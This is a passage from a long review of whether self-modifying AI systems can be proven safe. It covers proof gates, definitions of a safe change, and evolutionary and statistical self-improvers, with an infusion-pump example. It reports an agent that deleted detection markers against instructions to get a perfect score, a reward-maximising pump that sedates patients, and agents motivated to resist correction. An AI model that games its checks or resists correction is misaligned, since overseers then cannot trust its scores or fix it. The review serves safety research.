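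According to Fallenstein, Yudkowsky at first expected an agent to keep its goals as it improved if it could prove fifty interesting theorems that leading mathematicians found correct and insightful. Fallenstein replied that proving theorems would not test everything. It would not test, for example, whether the agent could work out what its goals meant if it discovered that its basic picture of the world was wrong. Yudkowsky seems to have changed his view considerably in response. Christiano, commenting on Fallenstein's post, regarded handling such discoveries as part of making good predictions about the world, and saw no special role for formal proof.

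Fallenstein still wanted something like proof for decisions where a mistake would be catastrophic. For example, an AI writing a database system could use informal judgement to choose its algorithms, then rigorous methods to check that the finished code met its specification.

### Requiring a safety proof for every change

A year earlier, Steinhardt and Fallenstein had argued about whether the self-trust problem would come up in practice, in the comments on Muehlhauser's 2013 post *The inefficiency of theoretical discovery*. Steinhardt pointed out that people predict their own future behaviour reasonably well. He added that computer scientists routinely prove facts about programs, although no method can do so for every program. Fallenstein called the second example "pretty terrible", because MIRI's argument did not depend on that general limit.

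Steinhardt then proposed that an AI could replace the part of its program that chooses actions with one that is easy to analyse. It could divide the possible states of the world into a finite number of groups and list every possible move from one group to another. A computer can check the whole list because it is finite. More generally, the AI could require a proof of safety for every proposed change. This would rule out some safe changes, but Steinhardt did not find that very restrictive.

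Fallenstein replied that MIRI's work had started from requiring a proof for every change. The first AI may be able to analyse the second in detail, but not the millionth, which a much cleverer predecessor will design using principles the first AI doesn't understand. So it has to argue that the millionth AI will be safe because each version builds only safe successors, which requires trusting proofs it has not seen. Fallenstein thought Steinhardt was making the same inference when he assumed that a change with a safety proof is safe. Steinhardt was not convinced that he would reason that way.

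Christiano took a position between the two in the thread. He agreed that nobody had a formal account of the thought "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality", and that programs which search for proofs face the Gödelian limit. But he said the aim was to form justified beliefs about such programs by any available means, including experience.

Steinhardt's method therefore works for direct approval, while Fallenstein's objection concerns delegation.

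Steinhardt complained more broadly that MIRI had not produced a concrete example of the obstacle, while the examples from his own field were evidence against it. Fallenstein answered that nobody could yet write down a real self-improving AI. An external reviewer, whose comments MIRI quoted in a response, likewise noted that Fallenstein and Kumar's later paper on HOL explored no concrete case of a self-updating program.

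### When the gate accepts only proofs

Christiano's argument is a reason not to build a proof gate, but it doesn't help a successor pass one. If the pump's program correctly estimates that a new version has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an overdose, the gate will still reject it for lack of a proof. The engineers could let good estimates override the gate, but the hospital would then be relying on the estimates.

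His count of the changes is more useful to them. If each generation in the reserve of thirty theories is 30 percent more capable than the last, the final version is about 2,600 times as capable as the first. If tens of changes are enough, the self-trust problem is minor even for a system that accepts only proofs. If the system has to replace its gate billions of times, its builders need one of the endless constructions, or a gate that no version can alter.

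Fallenstein discussed a protected gate of this kind in the comments on the 2014 post. Milawa can keep replacing its checker because the code that makes the switch never changes, so it needs no proof about that code. Fallenstein thought a similar arrangement could probably work for AIs that help programmers with low-level tasks, with a small protected layer that only people can modify. For an AI acting freely in the world it seemed "very problematic", because it would tie the system to a single architecture, though a hospital would probably want that restriction on its pump.

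With either choice, if there is a 5 percent chance that the specification omits a danger that some later version will cause, the long-run chance of avoiding disaster is at most 95 percent.

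## Can anyone state formally what a safe modification is?

So far the pump's specification has been a single limit on volume per hour. A gate that approves whole new versions of an AI system needs a more general formula for separating safe changes from unsafe ones. The table lists the six main candidates, with "old" meaning the running program and "new" its proposed successor.

| Kind of definition | What must hold before the new program takes over |
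|---|---|
| Higher expected utility | Switching now has a higher expected utility than carrying on |
| Identical behaviour | For every input x, new(x) = old(x) |
| Same goal | u_new = u_old, where u is the utility function a program maximises |
| Forbidden actions | In every run, at every time t, the new program's action is not on the list F |
| Risk that never rises | R(new) ≤ R(old), for some measure of risk R |
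| Better test score | Score(new) > Score(old) on a fixed set of tests |

### Higher expected utility

The Gödel machine uses expected utility. As Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, sets it up, the machine runs for T steps and receives a numerical reward r at each one. Its utility in state s and environment Env is typically the total reward it can still expect:

u(s, Env) = E[r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

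One part of the program deals with the outside world. Another part, the proof searcher, works through pairs that each consist of a replacement program and a proof. It stops when it proves a target theorem:

u(s with the switch on, Env) > u(s with the switch off, Env)

The switch is a single bit in memory. Turning it on hands control to the replacement, which may rewrite almost everything, including the proof searcher. While it is off, the search continues, so the right-hand side already includes the value of any better replacement the machine might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that, if the axioms are consistent, waiting for another replacement would never be better than making a switch the machine has proved useful. Switching to a replacement that leads to a disastrous rewrite in ten years has low utility today, because utility includes the rewards for the rest of the machine's life.

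To prove anything of this kind, the machine needs axioms about its hardware, its initial program, the rewards and the possible environments. Whether such axioms can describe the world well enough is a separate problem. The definition also assumes that the reward measures what people want. Schmidhuber mentions environments in which a machine gets the most reward by repeating one action as fast as possible. It may then delete most of its own software, including the proof searcher. He calls these environments uninteresting, but Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, treat a similar case as a serious danger. They argue that an agent extremely good at maximising a reward based on its observations would probably find a way to control those observations.

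Suppose the engineers reward the pump for every hour that a patient doesn't press the button for pain relief. A new version that sedates patients until they can't press the button would have a higher utility, and the gate would correctly accept a proof of this.

A change can also do damage that shows up only later. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) warns that a modification can improve expected performance while making the system worse at learning from future corrections. A utility that covers the machine's whole life, rather than just the next month, would include this loss, if anyone could calculate it.

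### Identical behaviour and the same goal

Requiring a new program to behave identically to the old one avoids defining good behaviour, but it assumes the old program is right. This suits a hospital that wants to move its pump software to a new chip without changing any doses. However, the gate would also reject every repair. For example, a version that fixes key bounce fails the test because it has to behave differently when someone types a zero. The engineers could allow differences wherever the old program is wrong, but then they would have to define "wrong".

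The formula in the table can also cause false approvals, because it compares only outputs. A new version might calculate every dose correctly but deliver it an hour late. If the engineers add timing to the comparison, the gate rejects any faster version.

Keeping the same goal gives a successor more freedom, since it can look for better ways to achieve that goal. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, examines whether a revision preserves authorised goals and constraints, or changes them only with human permission. It reports that researchers have proved conditional results about goal preservation for idealised agents. How these requirements hold up over many updates to systems based on large language models remains open. A language model has no line of code that contains its goal, so a gate has nothing obvious to compare between versions.

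Copying a formula exactly may not preserve the goal either. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent whose goal is to produce diamond, defined as a particular arrangement of atoms. If the agent adopts a model of the world based on quantum physics, someone has to work out which parts of the new model count as atoms. They call this the ontology identification problem.

A modest version of this could arise in pump software. Suppose the old and new programs are both written to keep "dose" equal to the prescription, but the old one calculates the dose from motor steps and the new one reads a flow sensor near the patient's arm. The programs then have different goals even though they share a formula. If the line leaks, the old program still calculates that the dose is correct, while the new one pumps faster.

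The definition also preserves mistakes. If the original goal gives too much weight to pain relief and too little to breathing, the gate rejects every successor that corrects the balance. Soares and Fallenstein expect agents to have an incentive to protect their preferences, even when those preferences conflict with what their programmers intended, and this gate would enforce that protection. The Gödel machine has the same weakness because it may change its utility function only when the change is provably better according to the old one. Letting people authorise a new goal avoids the problem, but they then decide which goals are safe.

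### A list of forbidden actions

The hourly limit on the pump forbids one kind of action:

For every t, V(t + 3600) − V(t) ≤ L.

A pump that delivers nothing satisfies this in every hour. If the pump is supplying insulin to someone with type 1 diabetes who has no other source, that underdose can be fatal. The engineers might therefore add a minimum, m:

For every t, m ≤ V(t + 3600) − V(t) ≤ L.

Now no successor can pass, because the model includes runs in which the syringe empties, and no program can deliver insulin from an empty syringe. Staff also need to be able to stop the pump when a patient's blood sugar is too low. So the engineers apply the minimum only when the syringe contains insulin, the line is clear and nobody has stopped the pump. If "the line is clear" means that the software has not reported a blockage, a program that keeps reporting false blockages satisfies the requirement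 while delivering nothing.

The hourly limit also leaves timing within the hour unrestricted. If L is 10 millilitres, the pump could deliver all 10 at once. A further limit of one-sixtieth of L per minute would prevent this, but it would also forbid the larger doses that patients need at meals.

The definition assumes that the list is complete, and each of these repairs depends on somebody noticing what is missing. That gets harder when a capable search process looks for programs that satisfy the list. Soares and Fallenstein describe an experiment by Bird and Layzell in which an evolutionary algorithm was supposed to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. It turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The experimenters could have forbidden radios only if they had thought of it. For the same reason, Soares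 and Fallenstein doubt that penalties for "manipulation" and "deception" would work. A capable agent with a reason to manipulate people could avoid whatever technical definitions its designers had chosen, so they would rather build agents that have no such reason.

### A risk that may never rise

Engineers could measure the overall risk and forbid any increase, instead of listing dangers. Steinhardt's danger score was one such idea. The definition assumes that someone can calculate the risk, R, of both the old and new programs. A proof that the new program's risk is at most 1 in 10,000 is not enough, because the gate also needs a proof that the old program's risk is at least that high.

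Which modifications the gate approves depends heavily on the choice of R. If R is the probability of an overdose, a pump that delivers nothing has a perfect score. If R is the expected number of deaths from any cause, a change that saves ten adults and kills nine children passes. If R covers only a week of calibration, the gate would refuse a version that makes slightly more errors during that week and far fewer afterwards.

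Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, considers risk over an endless series of proposed changes. Let pₙ and qₙ be the shares of safe and unsafe proposals that the gate would accept at step n. Scrivens has two requirements:

- The sum q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + … must be finite, so that the total risk is limited.
- The sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … must be infinite, so that the system never stops improving.

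A gate that classifies proposals by measurable features has trouble with this when safe and unsafe proposals can look alike. Scrivens shows that in this case pₙ is at most C × qₙ^β, for some constant C and some β below 1. If the gate lowers qₙ fast enough, for example in proportion to 1/n², pₙ must also fall fast enough for its sum to be finite. In one example with a million proposals, where the qₙ sum to 1, the pₙ of the best possible classifier sum to only about 87. The pₙ of a proof-based gate sum to about 500,000, with every qₙ equal to zero.

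This is a strong argument for proof, but it assumes that "safe" already has a definition. Scrivens starts with an oracle that labels every possible version of the system safe or unsafe. The simplest proof method in the paper is for a system that must avoid an obstacle. If the system's path is at least m metres from the obstacle, and changing its parameters by a distance d moves the path by at most K × d metres, then any change smaller than m/K is safe. This method needs a boundary from which to measure distance, and most dangers don't have one.

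### A better score on fixed tests

If a program's true quality is too hard to define or prove, a gate can use a test score instead. Moser and colleagues have results on both approaches.

Their theorem that no automatic gate can accept exactly the true improvements holds even if a program's quality is simply 1 when it eventually stops and outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. Letting the gate use randomness doesn't help if it has to be right at least two-thirds of the time in every case. Hiding the gate's code makes it harder to find the candidate that runs the gate on itself and then makes the decision wrong, but that candidate still exists. The theorem does not apply to a gate that consults a person.

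With a time limit on every test, a gate can simply run the tests. The self-referential trick fails, because a candidate that tries to run the whole gate inside itself runs out of time. But, as in the earlier example with ten tasks, updates that raise the timed score can lower the true score, which counts every task a program solves at any speed. With six tasks, the series that Moser and colleagues construct goes like this:

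| Version | Solves in time | Solves too late | Gets wrong | Timed score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1 to 6 | None | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 to 5 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 | 5 and 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 to 3 | None | 4 to 6 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts all three updates because the timed score rises from 0 to 3, even though the true score falls from 6 to 3. No version refers to itself or to the gate, and nobody is trying to cheat. A proof that each version beats the one before on the timed score would be correct. Comparing each version with the original as well wouldn't help, since version 3 also beats version 0 on that score.

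Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the tests with a longer time limit, which would show that the slow answers had been right. They leave open how fast the drift can grow if the source of the updates adapts to the retesting schedule. For some tasks, such as sounding an overdose alarm, the timed score is the right one anyway, because a response that comes an hour late is useless.

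### Why builders dropped proof

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites its own code but judged the rewrites by testing them. They argue that, without restrictive assumptions, nobody can prove in practice whether a change to an AI system will be beneficial. For example, a seemingly useful tool for running tests may confuse a coding agent if the tool was designed for a different setup. The effect depends on how the language model inside the agent responds, and nobody has axioms for that. By contrast, Schmidhuber's own example of an easy proof involved doubling the speed of a subroutine, where the benefit follows from the code.

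The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and some code that lets it run commands and edit files. The language model never changes, but the agent can rewrite the code around it. Each round goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
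3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts another 50, and on one of the benchmarks the best agents go on to 200.
5. The agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 percent on SWE-bench, where agents fix problems in real software projects. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The improvements also worked with a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the original agent solved 19.0 percent of SWE-bench tasks and the best evolved agent 59.5 percent.

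*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) cites higher scores for successors, 56.7 and 78.3 percent on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks. These systems use different language models, which may account for some of the gain.

The Darwin Gödel Machine does not require a new agent to score higher than its parent. At rounds 4 and 56 of the SWE-bench run, the new agent scored lower than its parent, but that lineage later produced an agent better than all its predecessors. A rule requiring a higher score each time would have rejected both agents.

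A modification can also raise an agent's score without fixing the problem being scored. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to stop a language model from inventing the results of tools it had never run. The agent's code inserted markers whenever a tool ran, so the scoring program could detect an imitated tool by finding those markers in the model's own text. One agent earned a perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications by removing the code that inserted the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The model still invented results, but the scoring program could no longer detect them. The best agent that had not cheated scored 1.67. The developers had hidden the scoring functions from the agents, and they found that this kind of cheating was more common without that precaution.

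Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace proof with a statistical certificate. The engineers choose a score between 0 and 1 and a source of test cases, and the utility of a program is its average score. The system freezes a candidate and compares it with the present version on fresh cases. Before attempt number k, it sets aside an allowance for error, such as:

αₖ = δ / (k × (k + 1))

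The total of these allowances never exceeds δ, however many attempts there are. If δ is 5 percent, the first attempt gets 2.5 percent, the second 0.83 percent and the third 0.42 percent. If the tests are valid, the system has at most a 5 percent chance of ever accepting a change that fails to raise the utility.

Without such control, mistakes are common. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 series of changes to a program for numerical integration. One system adopted any change that looked better on eight trial comparisons. At one of two accuracy levels, it accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5 percent of the series.

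The certificate can require a lot of evidence. Under Wu and colleagues' formula for a simple test, about 236,000 comparisons are enough for a 90 percent chance of approving a one-point improvement on the first attempt. By the hundredth attempt, the figure rises to about 500,000 because the allowance is much smaller. A ten-point improvement needs only about 2,400 comparisons on the first attempt.

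The certificate applies only to the score that the engineers chose. Suppose a pump scores 1 if the patient has a comfortable night and 0 otherwise, so a death counts the same as a restless night. If a new version makes five more patients in every 100 comfortable but kills one in 10,000, it raises the average score and its certificate is correct. The engineers could test for deaths separately, but they would need about 30,000 trials without a death to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below 1 in 10,000.

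These systems are typical. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, conclude from a review that practical self-improving systems have replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical approximations and benchmarks. The papers on the Darwin and Statistical Gödel Machines attribute this to the difficulty of modelling complex systems and proving what a change will do to them, not to Löb's theorem.

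### How well do people and language models write specifications?

Most of the recent evidence is about specifications for small pieces of ordinary software, which should be much easier to write than a definition of safety. A common type is the postcondition, a statement that must be true when a function finishes. One postcondition for a sorting function is "the output is in ascending order". Every correct sorting function satisfies it, but so does a function that throws the data away and returns an empty list, so the postcondition is too weak.

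*POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 420 functions from 121 open-source projects and an average of more than 20 broken versions of each. A set of postconditions counted as correct if the working function never violated it during the tests, and as complete if it also caught every broken version. GPT-5 had the best overall completeness of the five language models tested, but its sets were complete in at most 17 percent of cases for Python and 43 percent for Java. For most of the models, fewer than half of the correct sets were complete. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

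People did better in the same project, but they had a lot of help. A language model drafted postconditions for the reference answers, and where these were incomplete, two experts who could see the broken versions revised them until they caught every one. Even with this help, Zhang and Zhai had to leave out some functions and broken versions, mostly because the specification languages could not express what was needed. Someone who writes a specification for a new AI system doesn't have a list of everything that could go wrong.

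A program that passes verification may still have a poor specification. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives the example of a function that swaps upper and lower case and leaves other characters alone. A language model wrote a specification for it that requires only that a lower-case letter become some capital letter. The function could therefore turn "b" into "Q", and could return anything if the input isn't a lower-case letter. The verifier OpenJML accepted this specification. It also accepts the specification "true", which every function satisfies.

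The danger is greater when the program is wrong. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, collected 500 correct and 903 incorrect solutions to programming-contest problems. They asked GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro to write a specification from the problem description and the program, without saying whether the program was correct. A good specification should make an incorrect program fail verification. But some incorrect programs passed, either because the specification was too weak to expose the bug or because the model had copied the bug into it. With key bounce, a copied bug might be the rule "when the user types 0, the pump records 0 or 00".

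Wang and colleagues had the model work out the requirements before it looked at the program, then revise its specification with a second model as judge. This did not fully solve the problem. HoarePrompt, in which a language model reasons about the program in ordinary English, told correct programs from incorrect ones better than the formal specifications did. A pump that wrote both its successor and the successor's specification could make the same mistake in each, and the gate would approve the result.

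Readers may not notice a weak specification. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students trained in the specification language rated how well specifications captured what a program was meant to do. They rated those from two automatic systems about as highly as the reference ones, with no statistically significant difference. This is an encouraging sign of the automatic specifications' quality, but the study measured the students' opinions, not their ability to write a specification or find what was missing from one.

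### Narrow, learned and reviewed specifications

Perhaps nobody needs a general definition of safety. Soares and Fallenstein think that existing verification methods could ensure that a "smart" military drone obeys certain rules of engagement. They regard an artificial general who runs an entire war as a different kind of problem, because it has far more freedom and more opportunities to find unexpected strategies. An infusion pump is closer to the drone, because it affects the patient mainly through one motor. A handful of conditions on that motor, the alarms and the stop button might cover most of the ways its software could kill someone.

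Some tasks have an exact specification. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, the agent has to prove stated theorems, and it succeeds if Lean accepts the proof. The system also makes its benchmark harder as the agent improves, which reduces the problem of fixed tests. This works because success at mathematics is precisely defined, but the score doesn't measure what else the agent might do.

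A narrow specification is also useful alongside other checks. Suppose testing and clinical review let through 2 percent of unsafe versions, and the hourly limit rules out half of those. The hospital then approves only 1 percent. However weak its specification, adding the gate can't increase the share of unsafe versions approved unless the hospital tests less because it has a proof.

For systems with more freedom, Soares and Fallenstein favour agents that learn what people value, because they doubt that anyone can write it down. A gate could then require each new version to do better according to the learned values. This is the expected-utility definition again, with a utility function learned from data. A pump might learn a rule that fits all of 10,000 doses that nurses had corrected, but the rule could still be badly wrong about a drug that none of those patients took. Soares and Fallenstein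 also point out that if the learning method is flawed, the agent may have an incentive to resist attempts to fix it.

Language models could also draft specifications for people to review. *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports that postconditions written by language models caught one in eight of the real bugs in Defects4J, a collection from large Java projects. GPT-4's postconditions were substantially better than GPT-3.5's, so quality seems to improve with the model. The paper also suggests that reviewers could read less, because a single well-chosen class invariant, a property that a whole module must always preserve, can replace hundreds of specifications for individual functions. For the pump, one such invariant might be "the total delivered never exceeds the total prescribed".

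Reviewers can also test a specification before relying on it. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes wrote postconditions that were too weak, and the verifier accepted the programs anyway. The researchers found the weak ones with test assertions, which state the right answer for a particular input. If that answer doesn't follow from the specification, the specification is too weak. The pump's engineers could write the assertion "if a patient requests 2 millilitres and has had nothing in the past hour, the pump delivers 2 millilitres". This doesn't follow from the hourly limit, so the test would show that the specification allows underdoses. But an assertion covers only a case that somebody thought of, and proofs were supposed to overcome that weakness of testing.

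## Can a proof about a successor reach what it does in the world?

Even when everyone accepts the specification, a proof has to connect the successor's code to its effects on the patient. The code determines which commands the pump sends to its motor, and those commands help determine what happens in the patient's body. Proving things about the commands is a mathematical problem, though a very large one if a neural network chooses them. Proving anything about the body requires a mathematical model of it, and the model may be wrong.

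### From a network's weights to its commands

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and, in a common design, outputs zero if the total is negative. The weights come from training, so there is no line of code like the pump's limiter that a proof could rely on, and the prover has to work through the arithmetic.

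Suppose a tiny network reads a sensor value x between −1 and 1 and sets the pump's rate in millilitres per hour:

- a = max(0, x)
- b = max(0, −x)
- rate = 2 + a + b

The engineers want a proof that the rate never exceeds 3.5. The quickest method tracks the range of each quantity. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so this method proves only that the rate is at most 4. It does not account for the constraint that a and b cannot both be 1.

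A better method bounds each unit with a straight line. For x between −1 and 1, a is at most (1 + x)/2 and b is at most (1 − x)/2. These bounds add up to 1, so the rate is at most 3. The prover could also split the problem into cases. If x is positive, b is 0, and if x is negative, a is 0, so the rate is at most 3 in both cases.

In a network with many layers, the straight-line bounds get looser from one layer to the next, and the prover also has to split the proof into cases. Every unit whose total could be positive or negative doubles the number of cases, so 50 such units give about 10¹⁵. Good bounds often let a tool rule out whole groups of cases at once, but this isn't guaranteed.

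Much of this work concerns robustness, which Manino (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Certified Private Inference*, introduces with the observation that a little noise in the input can change a network's answer. Write f(x) for the answer to input x. A proof of robustness at x establishes this:

For every x′, if no entry of x′ differs from the same entry of x by more than ε, then f(x′) = f(x).

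If the pump used a network to recognise a blocked line from pressure readings, a proof of robustness for a given set of readings x would show that slight noise cannot change the network's classification. That classification could still be wrong, and the proof covers only readings close to x.

Research groups compare their tools in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. In 2025, eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. Memory is one of the main limits on how large a network a tool can handle. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* reduces the memory needed by dividing the proof into parts. A prover might show that the first ten layers always produce values in some set A, then show that the remaining layers give acceptable outputs for every value in A. If A is too loose for the rest of the proof to work, the method tightens it. On 140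 properties of seven networks, the method verified nearly seven times as many problems as the best existing tools.

Large language models are still far beyond the reach of formal verification. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis and likes the method, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a model with a few billion weights, very small by current standards, is far larger than the tools can usefully verify. Some proofs also treat a computer's arithmetic as exact, so a bound they establish may fail on a real machine, which rounds its results. For example, a computer that keeps about 16 digits calculates (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ as 0.

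### Proofs about a whole run

Robustness concerns one answer at a time, but a pump's command changes the patient's condition, which changes the next reading. Manino distinguishes closed-loop specifications, which cover this feedback, from open-loop ones, which cover only the network. One way to prove a closed-loop property is to calculate a set containing every state the system could reach by a given time. The set usually includes some states the system can't reach, and over a long run it may grow too large to prove anything. In a 2026 competition for systems of this kind, four tools attempted 12 problems.

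A certificate avoids following the run at all. Suppose a patient's body removes 20 percent of a drug each hour, after which the pump gives a dose u. If the body contained c units at the start of the hour, it contains 0.8c + u at the end. The amount must never exceed 10 units. It is enough to prove this:

For every c from 0 to 10, the dose u is at most 10 − 0.8c.

An amount that starts at 10 or less is then still 10 or less an hour later. The same argument applies to every later hour, so a statement about a single hour covers the whole run.

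Such certificates can be very hard to find for a complicated system. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann recommends training neural networks to find them. As with any proof, the method of finding a certificate doesn't have to be trustworthy if the checker is. But confirming that the condition holds in every state may also be difficult.

AI provers have probably done more for ordinary code than for trained networks. Code that a person designed usually works for a reason, which a prover can turn into a series of lemmas. A trained network may obey a limit without any explanation shorter than the full calculation, and mathematical skill helps little if no short proof exists. Even for code, Ammann describes low-effort proof at large scale as something still to be built. Proof effort has historically scaled poorly with system size, but Ammann expects AI to change that. People would then spend less time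 on proofs and more on auditing the specification and assumptions.

For the pump, the best way to deal with a large network is probably to cap each of its requests at 10 − 0.8c with the limiter described earlier, rather than to verify the network itself. The certificate then holds whatever the network's weights are. Ammann describes a more elaborate version, in which a monitor watches the main controller, a simple backup takes over if necessary, and a proof covers all three together.

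So the pump's gate can prove that the commands are right, provided that the body removes 20 percent of the drug an hour and c is the true amount in the body.

### Smith, Fetzer and their critics

Smith's 1985 essay is mainly about assumptions like these. Smith places a model between the program and the world. Logicians have a precise theory of how a program corresponds to a model, but according to Smith, nobody had a theory of how a model corresponds to the world.

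On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Its radar signals were reflecting off the moon, which had risen. The officers who assessed the threat thought an attack unlikely, since relations were fairly calm and the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York. Smith argues that a proof of correctness would not have prevented the alarm, because the designers' model didn't include the moon. A simulation wouldn't have helped either, since its programmers would have used the same model.

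Smith also considers a program that gives patients drugs. Its model of the patient might treat the absorption rate as proportional to weight or body surface area, or as a more complicated function of weight, age and sex, and it would ignore the patient's taste in music. Every model has to leave things out, but the injection goes into the actual patient, who has all the features the model left out.

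Suppose a patient's kidneys are failing and the body removes only 10 percent of the drug each hour. If the pump always gives the largest dose the certificate allows, the amount of drug, c, becomes 0.9c + (10 − 0.8c), or 10 + 0.1c, each hour. It rises towards 11.1 units, even though the proof contains no mistake.

Smith still considered proofs very useful, because writing one forces people to make their model explicit and often exposes bugs. The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program Verification* (1988), arguing that verification could not, even in theory, completely guarantee what programs do. He reasoned that people can prove things about an algorithm by deduction because it is a logical structure, but a running program causes physical events, and people can learn what causes what only from experience.

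Fetzer was partly responding to De Millo, Perlis and Lipton (1979), who had criticised program verification because hardly anyone wants to read a long, tedious proof about a program, whereas mathematicians read one another's proofs and find the mistakes. Proof checkers have since removed much of that difficulty, but Fetzer's objection would remain even if every proof were perfect.

Fetzer's article caused an uproar. In *Editorial Process Verification*, ten researchers (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989) called it "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They said Fetzer had attacked a straw man, since nobody in the field promised an absolute guarantee about physical machines. Fetzer replied that the computer scientist Tony Hoare had promised one.

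Hoare wrote that pure deduction could establish all the consequences of executing a program "in any given environment". The logician Jon Barwise left out those four words when he quoted the sentence in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, and a reader, Richard Dudley, objected. Barwise answered that "environment" could mean either the computer's physical surroundings or a mathematical description of them. If Hoare meant the physical surroundings, Fetzer was right that no proof is possible. If he meant the description, a proof is possible, but its usefulness depends on how accurate the description is.

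Some critics tried to show that the gap was too small to matter. Bevier, Young and a different Smith, whose letter Barwise discusses, pointed out that engineers can describe a computer down to its logic gates. A physical AND gate doesn't always behave like the mathematical function, but it comes very close. To deny that we can learn anything about the gate from the function would be to deny that physics is possible. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, likewise observes that E = mc² is a theorem about a mathematical model and has had quite dramatic effects in the real world.

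Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, offers a very short refutation of the claim that nothing can be proved about a physical program. If a specification is true of everything, anyone can prove with complete certainty that a real program on a real computer meets it. This does refute the claim, but a hospital could not use such a specification to tell a safe pump from an unsafe one, because every pump meets it.

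The two sides disagreed less than their tone suggested. Fetzer claimed to have accepted all along that verification could be a branch of applied mathematics. Fetzer (1990) wrote that a formal assessment without testing might be enough for a Nintendo game but not for radiation therapy. Paulson thinks the original argument works only against someone who wants to give up testing altogether. Gerwin Klein, who worked on the seL4 kernel, told Paulson that its developers still test the unverified parts, the timing, and whether the verified functions do what people expected.

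Barwise's distinction between two kinds of correctness is the most useful result of the debate for a proof gate. A program is correct if it carries out the intended algorithm, while a computer system is correct if it does the intended job in the world, which also requires an algorithm that suits the job. Barwise thought people could usually trust their models of computers, because they build them, but that their models of a computer's surroundings were much worse, especially their models of its users. He considered the solar system easy to model compared with what a user will believe and do.

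Nancy Leveson, who signed the letter against Fetzer, later largely agreed with Smith about what verification can show. In a passage that the blogger egdaylight quotes, she adds that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements.

Fetzer's reply to the ten researchers mentions software that modifies itself. Fetzer wrote that some cruise missiles could reprogram themselves on the way to their targets, so the only way to verify the new programs would be to establish their correctness while the missile was writing them. Although Fetzer meant this as a joke at the researchers' expense and invited them to go along on a flight, it fairly describes a proof gate.

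### Putting the world into the proof

The world model in Dalrymple and colleagues' "guaranteed safe AI" is meant to supply what Smith found missing. The model isn't guaranteed to be accurate, but it can include uncertainty. The engineers could assume that the body removes between 10 and 30 percent of the drug, rather than exactly 20 percent. The pump must then stay safe even for a patient whose body removes only 10 percent, so the dose can be at most 10 − 0.9c.

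This protects the patient with failing kidneys but leaves everyone else with less of the drug. When the body already contains 10 units, the largest permitted dose falls from 2 units to 1. A typical patient's level settles at about 9.1 units instead of 10. Widening the range restricts the pump further, and a range wide enough to cover every possible patient might leave it unable to relieve anyone's pain.

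The model can also contain probabilities. Ammann gives the example of a specification that limits the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. The comparison matters in a hospital because some patients will come to harm whatever the pump does. Ammann wants the modelling language to handle ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty, where nobody knows enough to assign a probability.

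Hatfield-Dodds objects that verifying a system against a world model only moves the problem. Instead of convincing people that the system is safe, engineers have to convince them that the world model is accurate enough and the verification is sound. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

Moving the problem can still help. A kidney specialist can criticise the claim "The body removes at least 10 percent an hour", and a laboratory can test it much more easily than "The pump is safe". But the advantage depends on having a short list of such claims. If the world model has a million equations, nobody can review them all, and an error in one may be as hard to find as an error in the program.

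### What happened to the programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million British programme that Dalrymple initially directed. It belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds high-risk research. The programme has changed considerably since it began in mid-2024, and it will run until the end of 2027.

| Part | Original plan | Position in late 2026 |
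|---|---|---|
| Tools for modelling and proof | Mainly for controlling physical systems | Bigger budget and wider scope, including software and hardware |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one organisation to develop AI that uses the tools | Cancelled, with the money moved to tools |
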